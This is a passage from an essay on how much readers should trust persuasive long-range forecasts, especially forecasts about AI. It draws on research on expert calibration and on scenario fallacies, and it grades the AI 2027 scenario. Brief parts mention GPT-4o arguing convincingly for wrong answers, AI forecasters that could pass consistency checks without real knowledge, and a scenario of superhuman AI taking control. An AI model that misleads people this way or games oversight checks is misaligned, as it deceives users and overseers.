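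One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for it by saying that a bedroom is private, and against it by saying that people in many households share one. Like many arguments about the future, the second argument describes a circumstance in which the answer would be wrong, but it is not evidence about the person in the question. The table shows the average ratings.

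| Argument shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Social: gap | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | General: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

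Reading a supporting argument made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible, the opposite of what we would expect if persuasiveness tracked truth. The gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40%. The gap was also smaller when people read arguments for both sides than when they read nothing, although right answers always seemed more plausible than wrong ones.

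The limits of the scale explain some of this, because right answers that start above 4 have little room to rise, unlike wrong answers that start near 2.4. These limits can't explain why a supporting argument lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious implies it is open to doubt. It can also be reasonable to lose confidence in a claim after hearing a weak argument for it, if you assume the speaker chose the best one available.

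Seventeen AI models rated the same answers and reacted somewhat differently. Supporting arguments raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers gained at least twice as much on average, so the gap between the two still shrank.

People already knew most of the answers in this experiment, so an argument for a right answer had little to add. Readers don't already know the answer to a hard question about 2040, so these results do not imply that wrong forecasts are generally more persuasive than right ones. But the experiment also showed that an AI model can argue for a wrong answer well enough to sway people, even on subjects they understand well. That probably applies to forecasts too, where readers have less knowledge of their own to help them resist it.

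### When the better argument wins

Good arguments are much better at beating bad ones when readers can check every step. Suppose Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Many people answer that there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes either way, and most people who follow the argument can see that it is right.

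In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people problems like this, then gave them arguments against the answers they had chosen. Many of those with a wrong answer switched to the right one, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. When people worked in groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident.

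Groups can do far better than their average member. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil used a logic problem in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of people working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups.

On such problems, being convinced by an argument is strong evidence that it is correct. Suppose a correct argument convinces half of the people who hear it and an incorrect one convinces one in fifty. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.02 = 25, so someone who gave the conclusion a 20% chance and found the argument convincing should move to about 86%. The ratings of forecasting rationales provide no evidence of a ratio anywhere near 25.

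Psychologists call answers like the one about Linda demonstrable. Laughlin and Ellis set out what this requires in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986). People must agree on the rules for deciding what is correct and have enough information to apply them. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when they are shown it, and the person who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show it.

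Forecasts meet few of these requirements. Forecasters accept the rules of probability, but they have no rule for deciding whether the best precedent for AI is electricity, the internet or nuclear weapons. The information is incomplete because much of what will determine the outcome has not happened yet. If one person says 10% and another says 30%, neither can prove the other wrong, and whoever is closer to the truth can't be sure of it.

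Readers can check some parts of a forecasting argument, such as whether a cited event took place, whether the arithmetic is right and whether the forecaster has understood the question. Errors here are a good reason to discount a forecast. But two essays about 2040 can both pass these checks even if one puts the chance of an event at 10% and the other puts it at 60%.

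## Are confident experts more accurate?

When two forecasts both pass a reader's checks, the reader may look at the forecasters' expertise, confidence and fame, which relate to accuracy in different ways. Expertise improves accuracy only up to a point, which a regular reader of a good newspaper may already have reached. Confidence is informative among forecasters who expect to be scored. In the best-known study of political experts, more famous experts were more overconfident.

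### How much expertise helps

That study is Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which followed anonymous professionals and came before ACE. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's review of the book (2007), he recruited 284 people whose work involved commentary or advice on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and the experts gave each a probability. Counting each set of three as one prediction gives about 27,500, which is why some accounts use a much lower total.

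Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, which gives each of three answers a one-third chance, and with simple rules that predict more of the same. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than the simple rules, while formal statistical models were more accurate than all of them.

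Specialists also struggled to forecast more accurately than professionals from other fields, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in their paper on long-range forecasts. Both groups did better than university undergraduates, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, so some knowledge helped. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge beyond roughly that of an attentive reader of a publication like The Economist adds little.

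Many reviewers went further and wrote that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading. They add that the main study covered forecasts of one, three or five years, so it could not show that forecasting further ahead is futile. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. He has a point, since a test without easy questions misses much of what experts know. But people mostly need expert forecasts on hard questions, such as those about AI in 2040.

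In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong also found little benefit from expertise. They gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water, and asked which of several decisions the parties had made. Experts were right in 32% of 106 forecasts and novices in 29% of 169, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. The experts were confident in their answers, yet those with more experience did no better than those with less. The study had so few forecasts that it might have missed a modest advantage for experts.

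Expertise helped forecasters in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020 to predict four figures for the end of the year. The typical expert predicted 30,000 deaths in the UK and the typical layperson 20,000. The official count was 75,346. The typical expert predicted 4 million infections and the typical layperson 250,000. A later estimate put the number at 6.4 million.

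Recchia and colleagues also asked experts and laypeople to give, for each of four questions, a range with a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would contain three of the four answers on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the laypeople's about 0.5. The experts knew more than the public but were still far too confident.

### Overconfidence, big ideas and fame

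Tetlock's experts had the same fault. He told the podcast Shrink Rap Radio that when they were 90% confident, events happened about 70% of the time, and when they were 70% confident, about 50% of the time. The formula for the expected Brier score shows how costly this is. If we treat the 90% forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions, their expected score is

(0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25

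which is the score for answering 50% every time. An honest 70% would have scored 0.21. On these forecasts, overconfidence cancelled out everything the experts knew.

The experts' confidence was still somewhat informative, because the events they felt surer about happened more often. A reader who knew their track record could treat a 90% forecast as 70%. But the right correction varies from person to person, so a reader can't work it out for an author with no track record.

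Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended on how they thought. He divided them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to many subjects, keep their analysis simple and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas and sources, and are more willing to say "maybe". They also say "however" more often, a habit that Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues later looked for in ACE rationales. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than the simple rules. Qualifications and political views did not explain the difference.

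According to LeCompte, hedgehogs were especially weak at long-term forecasts in their own fields. One possible reason is that specialists know more facts they can use to defend a fixed theory. These long-term forecasts looked only a few years ahead, but they are the closest evidence in the main study on people who write confident essays about 2040.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, one group gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true only 12% of the time.

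Hedgehogs make more than their share of spectacular correct predictions, as Gardner and Tetlock acknowledge in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), but they also raise many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 100 governments will fall. A hedgehog predicts 40 falls and gets 4 right, while a fox predicts 5 and gets 1 right. Only 10% of the hedgehog's warnings are correct, compared with 20% of the fox's. But people who remember only the governments that fell will think the hedgehog is the better forecaster, because the hedgehog foresaw four of the five.

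Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that hedgehogs are useful in combination. In Tetlock's data, the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes', because optimists and pessimists erred in opposite directions. Tschoegl says that when he was a bank economist in Tokyo, his clients' approach was roughly to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and then average the six forecasts. The extreme forecasts also gave the clients an idea of the range of possible outcomes. The method doesn't work for a reader who hears only the more eloquent hedgehog.

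Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock's book also reports that experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident (r = .37) and less prominent (r = .28). But fame is only a weak sign that an expert is less balanced. If scores are bell-shaped, the second correlation means that the more balanced of two randomly chosen experts is also the less prominent about 59% of the time.

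Tetlock thinks causation runs both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. Famous commentators have little reason to let anyone test their accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock point out that even a fairly good score would disappoint fans who expect deep insight, so it is safest for these commentators to keep giving opinions that nobody can check.

### When confidence matches accuracy

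Confidence was a much better guide to accuracy in ACE. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied thousands of forecasters over three years and found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. As new information arrived, both rose at about the same rate. Forecasters were overconfident by only 3%, mainly in the forecasts they were surest of, and by 1% if they had received training and worked in teams.

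Intelligence analysts can be too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and turned phrases such as "likely" into numbers where they could. The 2,013 forecasts they could score were very well calibrated, and the analysts erred mainly by being underconfident. This does not seem to be because the questions were easy, since the reports' most important judgments were as accurate as the rest. However, the other 1,609 forecasts were too vague to score.

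The conditions in ACE favoured good calibration. Its forecasters competed openly on accuracy and learned the results within months, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous and often had to wait years to find out whether they were right.

Quick feedback probably helps explain why weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions and soon see the results, are among the best-calibrated professionals. But feedback helps only if people learn from it. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder (2010), in *The Dynamics of Overconfidence*, found that stock market forecasters widened their ranges after failures as much as they narrowed them after successes. They still remained overconfident, and those with more market experience were more overconfident. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for foxes.

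Differences in time horizon make it hard to say how much each condition contributed. In one large set of ACE data, forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, so they had much less uncertainty to misjudge than someone looking five years ahead. The organisers assigned training and teamwork at random, which makes their effects easier to identify, but they did not randomise scoring, feedback or time horizon. Intelligence analysts work under different pressures. They may fear blame for a confident error more than they hope for credit for a bold success, which would make them cautious.

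An author writing about 2040 can get training in probability but won't get feedback on the forecast for many years. The forecasters' good calibration in ACE is therefore little reason to trust a confident long-range forecast, unless its author has been well calibrated on shorter-range questions. Even then, nobody knows how well that skill carries over to longer-range ones.

### Why listeners follow confident speakers

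People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise. One gave moderate, well-calibrated probabilities, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme ones. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser more knowledgeable.

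Trusting confident people is often sensible. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a report on Don Moore's research, people give narrower ranges on subjects they know better, so precise answers tend to go with expertise. This link can fail on complex, politicised subjects such as global warming, where lobbyists with an emphatic message can win out over scientists who stress uncertainties.

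Competition for listeners makes overconfidence worse. In experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), by Joseph Radzevick and Moore, volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs and could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before choosing, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's answer. The more confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers became more confident from round to round. This escalation disappeared when each guesser had only one adviser to accept or refuse. Guessers avoided advisers who had been wrong before, but confidence influenced their choices more.

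Listeners can lose trust in an overconfident speaker when they see a clear error. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with mock jurors in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). One witness was sure of everything, while another was sure of the main facts but unsure of a minor detail. The jurors initially found the fully confident witness more credible. When they learned that both witnesses were wrong about the detail, they found the other more credible, because that witness had been unsure about it.

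In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues had people judge possible advisers before and after learning how well the advisers had performed. Advisers who had expressed their overconfidence in words lost their appeal, but those who had shown it only through their manner stayed more popular than cautious advisers, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that turned out to be false.

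Long-range forecasters are rewarded for confidence years before they can be punished for being wrong, and even then they may escape correction. Tschoegl and Armstrong describe how hedgehogs explain away their misses by saying that the event almost happened or hasn't happened yet. Conditional forecasts allow another excuse. If someone predicts that a policy will cause a boom, and the government adopts a slightly different policy, the forecaster can say that the prediction was never tested.

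### Uncertain advice and vague advice

Audiences don't necessarily dislike uncertain advice, so forecasters may not have to exaggerate. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, describes 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who called one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

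A forecaster can therefore say "I am confident that the chance is about 30%" without losing the audience. This removes one excuse for false certainty. However, an honest forecaster may still lose readers to a rival who sounds surer, as happened in the experiments with competing advisers.

Vague wording can mislead more than a numerical estimate. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much such wording reduces accuracy.

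They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into two, three or seven categories and rounded each of 888,328 ACE forecasts to the midpoint of its category. The two-category version represents phrases such as "we judge", which tell a reader only that something is more likely than not. The three-category version represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-category version represents the wording that US intelligence guidelines recommend. The table shows how much rounding increased the Brier score on average, so larger numbers are worse. Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters in a year.

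| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven official categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 6.1% |

The official wording reduces most forecasters' accuracy only slightly, provided that writers and readers agree on what each phrase means. Coarser wording reduces it much more, especially for the best forecasters, who can distinguish very unlikely events from merely unlikely ones. If an event has a true chance of 2%, a forecaster who says 2% has an expected Brier score of about 0.02. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, worsens the score to about 0.07. A few questions with very large increases in Brier score inflate the superforecasters' average increases, but even their median increase was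 142% when forecasts were rounded to two categories.

Friedman and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data whether precision is as valuable in forecasts that look several years ahead. It may well be less valuable, since the least skilled group lost the least from rounding, and long-range forecasts are probably even less accurate than theirs. The difference between 31% and 34% for an event in 2040 may mean nothing. But "a real possibility" could describe either 10% or 40%, and that difference could still change what a government does.

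Vagueness also prevents readers from learning whom to trust. Mandel and Barnes could not score 44% of the intelligence forecasts, even though they knew what had happened. Someone who writes that AI "could transform" the economy by 2040 can claim to have been right whether or not it does.

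## Are coherent, detailed stories more likely to come true?

A detailed story about the future is less likely to come true than its conclusion alone, yet readers often find the story more believable. Detail is still useful because readers can check it later, unlike vague wording such as "could transform".

Coherence has two meanings here. Narrative coherence is how well the events in a story fit together, with a plausible cause for each. It can raise people's estimates of how likely the story is, even though the added detail should lower them. Probabilistic coherence, which tends to go with accuracy, means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability, so that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

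### Each added step lowers the probability

The conjunction rule says that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a scenario for 2040 has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each likely, even though the whole scenario probably won't happen. With ten such steps, the probability falls to about 11%.

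This limit applies to the whole story, not to its ending. If the five steps lead to a war, and there is a further 15% chance that the war starts some other way, the probability of war is 48%. So it is also a mistake to dismiss a forecast just because its supporting story has many steps.

### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professionals follow the conjunction rule, under which two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average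 estimate was more than three times as high.

The table shows this result and two similar ones. The averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
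| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The Poland result has a more charitable reading. Each forecaster saw only one version, and the mention of Poland may have alerted some of them to a danger the others had overlooked. In that case, the first group's mistake was failing to imagine that danger.

But people also break the rule when they can see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second answer. The causal link between age and heart attacks seems to explain much of this error. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made it.

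Simple changes to the question made this error less common. When students estimated percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. That fell to 31% when they first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when they answered in numbers of men out of 100. A reader of a long scenario can use both methods by estimating the probability of each step separately and then estimating how many of 100 possible futures would include every step.

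Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and perhaps more convincing, but can only lower its probability. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay on the experiment, extends the warning to futurists who add many details to their predictions.

Scenarios can also mislead by favouring outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds. A careful plan may be as likely to fail as to succeed, but it can fail in many ways, each unlikely by itself, so its failure is harder to tell as a story. Forecasts about technology may have the same problem, because it is easier to write a gripping account of AI transforming the economy by 2040 than of many small obstacles delaying it.

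These experiments show that people's probabilities are inconsistent, but not that their forecasts turn out worse. The events were also less than two years away. Nobody seems to have run the same test on forecasts for 15 years ahead and then scored the results.

### Why spelling out a possibility makes it seem likelier

Specific examples are often easier to think of than the general category they belong to. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. For seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, which include all the seven-letter "ing" words, the median was 4.7.

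Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, is a general account of such effects. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that description A brings to mind, then

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a reader gives "a major war by 2040" a support of 1 and "no major war" a support of 4. The reader will put the probability of war at 1/5, or 20%. Now suppose a writer describes the war as "a war over Taiwan, a war in the Baltic, an accidental war or some other major war". If the list brings more reasons to mind and doubles the support, the reader's estimate rises to 2/6, or 33%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the world. Listing ways peace might last would lower the estimate again, so a writer can influence readers just by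 choosing which side to describe in detail.

This affects experts too. Governments and companies use scenario exercises to make planners consider more possibilities. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes asking experts to imagine in detail how different futures for Canada and Japan might come about. The experts then raised their probabilities for so many of these futures that the totals for mutually exclusive outcomes exceeded 100%. Foxes, otherwise the better forecasters, were more susceptible than hedgehogs, perhaps because they find it easier to see how many different things could happen.

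If an expert gives three mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 50%, 40% and 40%, the total is 130%, so at least one estimate is too high. Dividing each by 1.3 gives 38%, 31% and 31%, which add up to 100%, but this doesn't show which of the original estimates were too high.

### Probabilities that obey the rules

For any incoherent set of probabilities, meaning one that breaks the rules of probability, some coherent set scores better for accuracy whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. Whichever occurs, the two Brier scores (lower is better) add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces the total to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

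Coherence alone doesn't make a forecast good. A forecaster can give a nearly impossible event a 99% chance of happening and a 1% chance of not happening, and still be coherent.

Still, people whose probabilities are more coherent tend to forecast better. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) cites three studies in which group forecasts improved when researchers gave these people more weight. It also cites a 2024 study that used probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters. One likely reason is that people who are careful with probabilities are also careful with evidence.

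Researchers can easily run the same kind of check on AI models. They ask a model for the probability of an event, of its opposite, and of the event combined with another one, and then measure how far the answers violate the rules of probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Researchers can find contradictions in forecasts about 2040 without waiting for the outcomes, which also makes consistency checks attractive for overseeing AI. But a model could learn to give consistent answers without learning anything about the future.

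### Forecasts that fit their own arguments

Gorur and colleagues tested a different kind of coherence: whether a forecast fits the forecaster's own view of the arguments. In their 2026 study of ACE rationales, Karvetski and colleagues found that one of the best signs of a good forecast was a similar quality, a probability that fits the written rationale.

In their system, people vote on arguments for and against a claim, and a formula turns the votes into a score between 0 and 1. The claim starts at 0.5, and so does each argument that a person agrees with. Arguments on the same side combine as one minus the product of their shortfalls from 1, so two supporting arguments have a joint strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the person also accepts one opposing argument, with strength 0.5, the claim's score becomes

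0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625

Since this is above 0.5, the person's forecast should be above some starting probability, such as 50% or a betting market's estimate. If it isn't, the researchers discard the forecast.

In the first test, 169 visitors to a London festival in June 2024 forecast three events that were at most a few months away. Their forecasts were scored by how close they came to the estimate of a betting market or a forecasting website, not by the outcome. The table shows the average forecasts, with the number of people in brackets.

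| Question | Market or website | Everyone | Kept, 50% as starting point | Kept, market or website as starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England win Euro 2024 | 20% | 38% (83) | 39% (31) | 35% (27) |
| Labour win a majority | 95% | 61% (54) | 61% (25) | 63% (6) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 60% (38) | 65% (20) | 77% (6) |

In the last column, which looks best, the researchers used the same estimate to choose which forecasts to keep and to judge the result. The filter there also left only six people for two of the questions. With a starting point of 50%, which avoids this circularity, the filter made little difference except on the Nvidia question.

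The second test used real outcomes. Four AI models from 2023 and 2024 judged 2,923 possible answers to questions from Good Judgment Open. Each model also generated one argument for and one against each answer, and rated their strength. Keeping only the forecasts that fitted the arguments raised accuracy from 69–77% to 78–82%. However, this discarded 41% to 56% of the forecasts, and the rest may have been on easier questions. The 2,923 answers came from only 595 questions, so if each question had one right answer, a model that rejected every answer would have been right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the filtered forecasts.

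In the third test, people online saw which arguments a fictional forecaster called Alex accepted, then judged Alex's forecasts. The 46 participants who passed the attention checks agreed with 44 of the 56 forecasts that fitted Alex's arguments (79%) and 76 of the 128 that did not (59%). So readers noticed the mismatch to some extent, but they still accepted most of the forecasts that contradicted Alex's reasoning.

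### The case for writing detailed scenarios

Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but in an interview with Clara Collier (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026) he defends writing such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Working through each step can show that a future which seemed absurd is plausible, or that one which seemed plausible has a plot hole. It can also raise questions that nobody had thought to ask. Two people who disagree about an abstraction such as "fast takeoff" can compare stories to find out what each means.

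Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

This defence works only if readers score the parts separately. If a scenario makes 40 independent claims, each 70% likely, the chance that all of them come true is less than one in a million, but about 28 of them should. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from finding a single error or a single success. A proper score also needs a probability for each claim, which scenarios seldom give, and a comparison with what other people expected.

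### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. It looked about five years ahead and is one of the few detailed, long-range AI scenarios old enough to check. He and Collier reviewed it in 2026.

Kokotajlo got a lot right. He expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, with training runs that cost over $100 million and enough revenue to pay for them. He predicted a conflict between the US and China over chips, although he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He also thought that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work for longer in organised groups, much like today's AI agents. He expected AI assistants to take off in 2026, with no effect yet on economic growth.

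His main errors were about politics and factories. He expected widespread, effective AI propaganda and censorship that would leave American liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026, and Collier thinks this basically did not happen. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse.

In the propaganda story, AI makes persuasion cheap, companies use it for their own side, their opponents build alternatives, and the internet splits. The story is coherent because each step gives a reason for the next, but the first step was much weaker than forecast. The successful predictions mostly came from extending existing trends and asking what developers would obviously try next.

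This grading is informal, since the author took part in it and nobody had fixed the scoring rules in advance. The essay is also famous partly because it did well, and detailed stories from 2021 that went wrong are less likely to be revisited in an anniversary interview.

### "AI 2027"

The gradings of *AI 2027* are more systematic, although its own authors produced the most detailed ones. They measure AI's pace of progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 75% means that AI took 12 months to reach a level it reaches in nine months in the scenario.

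AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted and found most of the other claims on pace. The best score on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

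The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within subjects first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Some of the other claims were also easy. The graders admit that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

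The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone with no connection to *AI 2027*, listed 53 predictions in April. It rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, and the other 22 as still emerging or untestable. The success rate is 26% if only confirmed predictions count, 51% if those ahead of schedule or on track count too, and 87% if we also leave out the 22 without a clear result.

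Loose matches are another problem. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed more cautious estimates to the original AI 2027 project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that a story is hard to score, then lists what it calls an unnerving number of parallels. One match is close: the scenario's leading AI became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and the AI company Anthropic reported the same of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Another is looser. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lost their positions inside a company, which FutureSearch compares to the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, later blocked by a judge. The themes are similar, but a strict grader would not count this as a correct prediction.

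In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also reported clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects, security at AI companies was worse than predicted, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public was thinking about AI.

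Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of recent years. He relies on the *AI 2027* authors' own figure of 70% to 90%, but his revenue comparison is a separate check. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters were also too cautious. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already passed $100 billion in July.

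A detailed story can therefore be a better guide than cautious forecasts with fewer details. But many of the story's correct predictions depend on one assumption, that AI would improve very quickly, so they are far from independent, like the results of 50 states in one election. A cautious forecaster who assumed the opposite would have been wrong on many of the same points.

Critics have also made mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the later dates in Kokotajlo's updated forecasts as a sign that the scenario had failed. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never said that 2027 was more likely than not. It was their single most likely year, and their median dates were later. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can match a top company's best programmers slipped to late 2029 by January 2026,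 and in April he moved it about a year and a half earlier. Marcus also argued that skilled storytelling by outside groups draws attention away from flaws in the AI companies' own claims, which is a fair worry about persuasion.

It has since moved again. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave a speed-up that large by then less than a 4% chance. They now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts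 the chance of this at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

None of these gradings can yet test the most dramatic part of *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI systems become able to take control from humanity. The forecast's early successes make that part more likely to the extent that it depends on rapid progress. It also depends on what goals such systems would have and whether people could stop them, and revenue figures and coding scores provide little evidence about either.

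## What does the record of long-range forecasts show?

Some forecasts that looked 20 or 30 years ahead were much better than guesswork, but the overall record is hard to interpret. Reviews of old technology forecasts have found accuracy rates ranging from 3% to 76%, and much of that gap comes from differences in how reviewers chose and scored the forecasts. None of the studies reviewed here compared how persuasive a forecast was when it first appeared with how accurate it proved decades later. They can still show how accurate long-range forecasts have been, and whether anything else observable at the time helped identify the more accurate ones.

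### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

While Tetlock was collecting forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment*, he also asked some participants about events up to 25 years away. Few people expected forecasters to show any skill that far ahead, so these questions were a sideline. Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last of them until 2022.

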